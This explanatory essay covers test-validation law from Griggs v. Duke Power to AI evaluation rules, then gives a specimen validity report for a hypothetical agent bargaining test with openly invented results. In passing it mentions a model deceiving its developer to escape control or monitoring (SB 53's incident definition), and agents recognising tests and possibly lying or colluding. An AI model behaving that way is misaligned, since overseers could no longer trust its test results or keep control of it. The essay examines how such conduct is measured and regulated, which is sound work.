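American law on test validation began with a case against Duke Power, a power company in North Carolina. Until 1965, the company let Black employees work only in its labour department, where the highest-paid job paid less than the lowest-paid job in any other department. On the day the Civil Rights Act's employment rules took effect, the company began requiring new staff in the higher-paying departments to pass two general aptitude tests.

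In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled that if a requirement disproportionately excludes Black applicants, the employer must show that it is related to the job, regardless of the employer's intentions. Duke Power had never studied whether its requirements were related to the job, and white employees who had joined before the company introduced them were still doing the work well.

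*Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975) showed that a poor study would not satisfy the courts. Shortly before the trial, a paper mill had an expert compare employees' test scores with supervisors' rankings. The Supreme Court found four main faults:

- The tests predicted the rankings in some groups of jobs but not in others.
- Supervisors had ranked employees by a vague standard, so nobody could tell what they had judged.
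- The study concentrated on jobs near the top of the promotion ladder, although the mill used the tests for entry-level jobs.
- It covered experienced white workers, while many applicants were young, inexperienced and not white.

The Court also noted that the mill's own officials had run the study with a trial approaching, and said such studies need careful scrutiny. Most of these objections would apply to an AI developer that validated a test on its own well-behaved models, using its own grader, just before a regulator's hearing.

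In 1978 four federal agencies issued the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*. *Scientific, Legal, and Ethical Concerns About AI-Based Personnel Selection Tools* (Tippins, Oswald and McPhail, 2021) explains that the guidelines cover anything an employer uses to make an employment decision, including interviews and application forms. A test's reputation, its publisher's brochures and testimonials from other users don't count as evidence of validity.

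The duty to show validity arises only when a test has adverse impact, meaning it excludes one group substantially more often than another. The agencies' rule of thumb is that a group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Suppose 60 of 100 white applicants pass a test. If 42 of 100 Black applicants pass, the ratio is 42 / 60 = 0.70, and the employer may have to produce a validity study. If 50 pass, the ratio is 0.83, and the employer usually doesn't have to produce one, even if the test doesn't predict job performance.

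The law protects applicants from discrimination, but it does not stop employers from buying a useless test. Employers have therefore had more legal reason to validate cognitive ability tests, which show large average differences between racial groups, than integrity tests, which show small ones.

In 1989, the Supreme Court made adverse impact cases easier for employers to win, but Congress restored the employer's burden of proof in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. Once applicants prove adverse impact, the employer must show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does so, applicants can still win by identifying an equally useful practice with less adverse impact that the employer refuses to adopt.

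A company choosing between AI agents to negotiate with suppliers has no such duty, because the agents are not applicants with rights under the Act. But if it uses an agent to screen job applicants, the agent's ratings become a selection procedure. Tippins and colleagues report that many AI hiring tools come with little documentation of how their makers developed them or whether they improve on older methods. They cite a review of 18 vendors, which generally disclosed little about their practices.

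### What changed after April 2025

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against disparate-impact liability, the legal name for the *Griggs* principle. The order directed federal agencies to give such cases low priority and to review the ones they already had. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal employment law, then told its staff to close by the end of September pending complaints based only on disparate impact. In December 2025, the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money.

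An executive order can't repeal an act of Congress, so the 1991 burden of proof remained in the statute and applicants could still sue. In May 2025, a month after the order, a federal judge in California allowed applicants to proceed with a nationwide collective action claiming that Workday's screening software disadvantages older applicants. The Uniform Guidelines are more vulnerable, because the agencies that issued them can withdraw them without Congress. The order makes federal investigators much less likely to ask an employer for a validity study, but the employer may still need one in court.

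State and local rules also remain in effect, although some of them don't concern validity. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to have an independent audit every year. The audit compares selection rates between groups and doesn't measure how well the tool predicts job performance, so a tool that chose applicants at random would probably do well.

### Courts and criminal risk instruments

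Criminal courts have allowed risk instruments with less evidence than the U.S. Supreme Court required of an employer in *Albemarle*. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged a six-year prison sentence from a Wisconsin judge who had seen his high COMPAS scores. He argued that he could not contest the scores because the company kept its formula secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, but ruled that a COMPAS score can't be the deciding factor and that every report containing one must carry warnings. One warning was that nobody had yet completed a validation study on Wisconsin's population, but the court did not require such a study before judges used the scores.

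Canada's Supreme Court went further in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018). Canadian law requires the prison service to take all reasonable steps to keep its information about prisoners accurate. The majority held that this duty covers test scores, which the government had disputed, and that the service had broken the law by using five instruments for years without investigating doubts about their accuracy for Indigenous prisoners. The court did not find the instruments inaccurate or ban them, and it rejected Jeffrey Ewert's constitutional claims. The duty to investigate arose from a credible doubt about accuracy and, unlike in the American employment cases, did not depend on proof that the scores had harmed one group more than another.

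Some legislatures require validation directly. Under a 2019 California law, county agencies that use a risk instrument for people awaiting trial must test it for accuracy, reliability and bias by race or sex at least every three years, and publish the results. New York's bail law of the same year requires regular revalidation and lets the public see the studies. The First Step Act of 2018 requires yearly revalidation of the instrument used for federal prisoners. These laws require agencies to measure accuracy but set no minimum, so an instrument with an AUC of 0.57 could meet them.

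### Rules for AI developers

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (July 2025) comes closest to asking AI developers for predictive evidence. The code is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models and covers both what they can do and what they tend to do. Developers who sign it agree to monitor their models after release and to make their evaluations externally valid, meaning that the results represent how a model behaves outside the test.

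The first commitment concerns the predictor and the second could supply a criterion, but the code doesn't require developers to compare the predictor with the criterion. A developer could argue that its test is externally valid simply because the test environment is realistic. Developers submit their full reports to the EU's AI Office, so outside researchers may not be able to judge that argument.

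California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on public disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks and, for each new frontier model, a summary of those assessments. The law bans false or misleading statements about these risks, but a developer can still truthfully report a score from a test with no predictive validity.

The law's rules on incidents are more promising for validation. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to escape control or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A report of this deception would record a disposition in real use, and AI researchers usually lack such records. But these incidents should be rare, a report won't include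 how many opportunities the model had to misbehave, and the state will publish only anonymised totals. Researchers could use the reports to learn which behaviours to test for, but not to calculate a validity coefficient.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). An auditor might well ask how a developer knows that its tests are predictive. But none of the three state laws requires developers to compare test scores with how models behave after release, so California requires more evidence for a county's bail questionnaire than for a frontier AI model's safety tests.

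### Proposals for reporting AI evaluations

Researchers have proposed stricter reporting than these laws require. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% rely mainly or only on the share of replies that pass or fail, typically without a confidence interval. Only 34% specify which risks they cover. Thirty-six benchmarks distinguish between more and less severe harm, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale.

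Yu and colleagues recommend calling a benchmark result an "observed frequency" instead of a probability, and adjusting it for how often users make each kind of request:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries

They illustrate this with refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, and with queries from WildChat. The last column below shows the formula's results for their figures.

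| Type of request | Refused on the benchmark | Share of real queries | Expected unrefused requests per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 153 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 901 |

For the last two rows, the paper gives about 1,150 and 120 instead. Swapping the two shares of real queries produces those numbers, so the paper has either the shares or the results in the wrong rows. The general point still holds, because refusal rates that all exceed 80% can imply very different amounts of exposure.

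The formula adjusts for what users ask, but assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as it refuses benchmark prompts. A validation study would have to test that assumption, for example by comparing forecasts with real conversations, as OpenAI did.

Caban focuses on graders. Of 55 papers on evaluating AI agents, 26 reported no measure of agreement between graders that corrects for chance. Caban proposes minimum values of Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when graders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. The minimums are 0.67 for exploratory research, 0.70 for scoring safety or bias, and 0.80 when a score decides whether a company can deploy a system.

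These thresholds help check a criterion, but graders can agree about a meaningless result. Caban cites a review in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks in one benchmark, a flaw in the tasks that even perfect agreement between graders would not have fixed.

Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, match each kind of evidence about AI recruitment systems to the strongest claim it can support. Completing a recruiting task shows only that an agent can do the task. To claim that it picks people who will perform well, its makers need evidence about those people's later performance. Likewise, the bargaining games on their own support claims only about how agents play.

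ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a four-stage method from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology for organisations that want to design their own AI evaluations. The method is still a draft, and its comment period closed on October 6, 2026.

### A specimen validity report

The table below is a short validity report for the hypothetical bargaining test, with invented results. Numbers after "Standards" and "TRIPOD+AI" refer to items in those documents. Some entries come from the newer AI proposals, and another follows the *International Journal of Testing* (IJT), whose editors ask authors to include all the test items or at least some examples.

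No existing standard was written to address evaluation awareness. Standard 1.12 is the closest, because it calls for evidence about test-takers' mental processes when the meaning of a score depends on them. The lower limit of the confidence interval is close to zero, so a careful buyer would consider this test promising but wait for a second study with more model versions.

| Item | Entry | Source |
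|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Choosing between AI agents that will negotiate with suppliers | Standards 1.1 |
| Uses without evidence | Ending human oversight; predicting lies, collusion or rare severe breaches | Standards 1.3; Yu and colleagues |
| Test | 100 games per agent, with the terms in view; example games attached | IJT |
| Sample | 200 deployments with full logs, covering ten model versions and 14 companies | Standards 1.8; TRIPOD+AI 6 |
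| Missing cases | 12 more deployments ended early; including their partial logs gives a validity of 0.28 | Standards 1.8; TRIPOD+AI 11 |
| Timing | Games in the week before deployment; logs from the next six months | Standards 1.10; TRIPOD+AI 8 |
| Changes during the study | Companies edited the instructions of 38 agents; validity among the other 162 is 0.33 | Standards 1.10 |
| Criterion | Share of logged agreements kept: average 96%, standard deviation 2 points | Standards 1.17 |
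| Grading | Two unrelated graders, neither shown the game scores; alpha 0.82 | Standards 1.9; TRIPOD+AI 8; Caban |
| Uncorrected validity | 0.30 | Standards 1.21 |
| Corrected validity | 0.35, for a criterion reliability of 0.75; no correction for range restriction, because the spread among rejected agents is unknown | Standards 1.21; SIOP Principles |
| Uncertainty | 95% interval for the uncorrected figure 0.03 to 0.53, treating the 200 related deployments as about 52 independent ones | Standards 1.20; TRIPOD+AI 23 |
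| Calibration | Formula from an earlier pilot predicted 3.6% broken agreements; actual rate 4.0% | TRIPOD+AI 12 and 23 |
| Results by score | Broken agreements: 3.2% in the top fifth of scores, 4.8% in the bottom fifth | Standards 1.18 |
| Added value | Capability benchmark alone 0.20; with game scores 0.34 | Standards 1.19 |
| Recognition of the test | When asked afterwards, agents identified 90% of games as tests; effect on play unknown | Standards 1.12 |
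| Training on the test | One developer says it used no similar games in training; three did not answer | Standards 1.7 |
| Registration | Authors filed the analysis plan and list of companies before any agent played | TRIPOD+AI 18 |
| Conflicts of interest | The test's seller paid for the study and ran the games; an outside group graded the logs | RAGEE; TRIPOD+AI 18 |
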